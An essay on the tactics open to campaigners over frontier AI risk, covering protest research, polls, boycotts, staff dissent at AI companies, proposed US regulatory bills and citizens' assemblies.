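Most research on protest concerns other causes. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied how white Americans voted in counties near Black-led protests in the 1960s. Non-violent protests moved votes towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans, probably by enough to elect Richard Nixon in 1968.

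In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used the weather to test whether protests change votes or only reflect existing opinions. The conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Fewer people came where it rained, and Republicans won fewer votes in those places the following year. Since rain has nothing to do with an area's politics, the rallies probably caused the difference. Each extra protester produced more than one extra Republican vote.

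The evidence on disruptive tactics is mixed. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found that people who read about protesters using tactics such as blocking roads or damaging property supported the movement less, even if they sympathised with its cause. But *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) found that one group's radical tactics can make a moderate group more popular by comparison. Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, may be an example. The public disliked the protests, but Transformer reports that they raised the profile of the issue and that moderate groups then won policy changes. Transformer's account comes from Social Change Lab, a research group that wants more protest over AI. The experiments measured people's opinions just after they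 read a description, and those opinions may not last.

AI campaigners can be fairly confident that large, peaceful marches help and that violence hurts. Blocking roads is riskier, because it helps moderate groups only if the public can tell them apart from the radicals. Many people would struggle to distinguish Stop AI, Stop the AI Race and PauseAI.

### Votes and custom

Polls show broad support for regulation. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found that 86 percent of American voters would require developers to be able to shut a model down. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 72 percent would feel more comfortable with AI if there were laws on it, up from 62 percent two years earlier. But a shutdown switch is easy to favour because it seems to have no downside, and a poll doesn't measure how many people would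 change their vote over it. Candidates also stand for many policies at once. Voters have had more effect when they voted on a single issue, as in the local ballot measures on data centres.

Customers have less influence over catastrophic risk than GPT-4o's users had over the product they missed. Someone who cancels ChatGPT for fear of an AI catastrophe will probably either switch to another developer in the same race or take away too little revenue to matter to the company. Brayden King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), a study of American boycotts, found that companies were more likely to give in when the press covered the boycott heavily. A boycott can therefore work with few participants, but the company must be able to meet its demand without giving up its main business.

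Control over land and electricity is a stronger form of pressure because developers need both, but councils have mostly used it to bargain over bills and pollution.

### Staff who object

Researchers at AI companies come closest to the position of the AIDS patients, because the work can't go on without them. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* credits them with making Google withdraw. But the Pentagon carried on with other contractors, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

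The strongest show of staff power was in support of a chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many employees owned shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The signatories included chief executives, so the statement was not really dissent. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to it. The bill would have a federal agency track this kind of research but would not slow it.

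In the autumn, after Coxon left Anthropic, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, October 2026). On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). The company said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns. The researchers disputed this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said that talking to METR, the outside evaluator, was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. All three feared that the firings had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

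Legislators' words suggest that the insiders' warnings affected them more than the marches did. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, a newsletter published days after Coxon's warning, Senator Schiff (2026) gives the message from experts and executives as the reason to act. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quotes a congresswoman asking how many more engineers and scientists at AI companies would have to warn Congress. Politicians may prefer to cite experts even when crowds have moved them, but the order of events also suggests that the warnings had more effect, since the crowds in London grew after Coxon spoke.

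Resigning uses up a researcher's influence, though, because it makes news once and the company can then hire somebody less worried. If companies automate their research, as the signatories fear, staff may also lose their power, because companies will need fewer people who might refuse to do the work.

### What the bills would add

No federal official has had a clear legal duty to hear campaigners who want a frontier model stopped. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing before sale (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). After the September warnings they pressed congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Another Senate draft from that month would have let the government block models but would also have overridden state AI laws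 (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That would have been a bad trade for groups like the chatbot families, who have won most of their victories in the states.

Each of the three main proposals of late 2026 would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

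| Proposal | What sets it apart | What campaigners could press on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Whether the regulator should block a particular model |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model is released | Every release, before it happens |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for harm to third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | What the evaluators find, how fast is too fast, and damages for people a model has harmed |

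The MONITOR Act would help campaigners most. An approval rule makes the company wait for a decision, so campaigners have a date to organise around and somebody to blame. If the regulator only has a power to block, it has to act before anything changes, and an official who does nothing may never have to explain why.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Its sponsors promise fines and emergency authority to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, and at that pace it would release about seven more during those 18 months.

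The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that harmed thousands of teenagers one at a time would not meet this definition. Campaigners would also have to argue about whether a risk was "foreseeable and material", which takes the kind of technical knowledge that ACT UP's members taught themselves.

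People campaigning over frontier AI risks would find it harder to sue than the NAACP did in Southaven. Residents there can point to fumes from particular turbines, but someone who fears an AI catastrophe has the same complaint as everyone else. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court held that people who sue in federal court must show a concrete injury of their own, even if Congress has said that any citizen may sue.

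A new regulator would also hear from people who want models approved. Wilson warned that after such a law passes, the public tends to lose interest while the industry keeps dealing with the agency every week. An AI regulator might therefore face developers and eager customers at every decision, much as the FDA faced Sarepta and the Duchenne families, with few people speaking for those a mistake would harm.

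### Who speaks for everyone

If a technology threatens everybody, any group can claim to speak for its victims, and researchers and well-funded organisations are best placed to do so. Their priorities differ from the public's. *Notes from the other existential risk* reports that when Anthropic asked people about their worries, 64 percent named job losses and 27 percent named AI that turns against human wishes, the lowest figure of all. Don Beyer, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, said the sponsors were seeking advice on the text from "experts and safety leaders".

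Broadening the movement brings in the public's worries, but it also changes what the movement asks for. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists founded Irreplaceable, which organised the October walkout. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including the Women's March, National Nurses United and Food & Water Watch. Some protesters outside OpenAI carried signs about data centres' water use. The writer Anton Leicht expects a broad movement to end up backing misguided policies and to make serious safety organisations look like cranks. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab replies that specialists underestimate how well the public can understand a complicated subject. PauseAI's American branch worries more about becoming one party's cause, as climate change did, and most of the walkout's partners are on the left.

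The best reply to the charge that campaigners are self-appointed is that warning about a risk is different from deciding what to do about it. An engineer who says that a bridge may collapse isn't claiming to represent the drivers, and only needs to be right about the bridge. But a decision to close the bridge has to take into account the people who use it to get to work. A pause in AI development would also have downsides, and the people affected might reasonably disagree about it. For example, someone with two years to live who hopes that AI will find a cure might oppose a pause that a healthy 20-year-old wants.

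A citizens' assembly is one way to find out what the public would choose. Its members hear evidence before they make recommendations. Because they are chosen by lottery and usually paid to attend, the result doesn't depend on who has the time or the anger to campaign. Britain has held an assembly on AI, which Pull The Plug, one of the groups behind the December march, calls the country's first major one. The group arranged a public meeting after the march to discuss the results. Organisers can still bias an assembly through their choice of questions and witnesses, and a government can ignore its recommendations.
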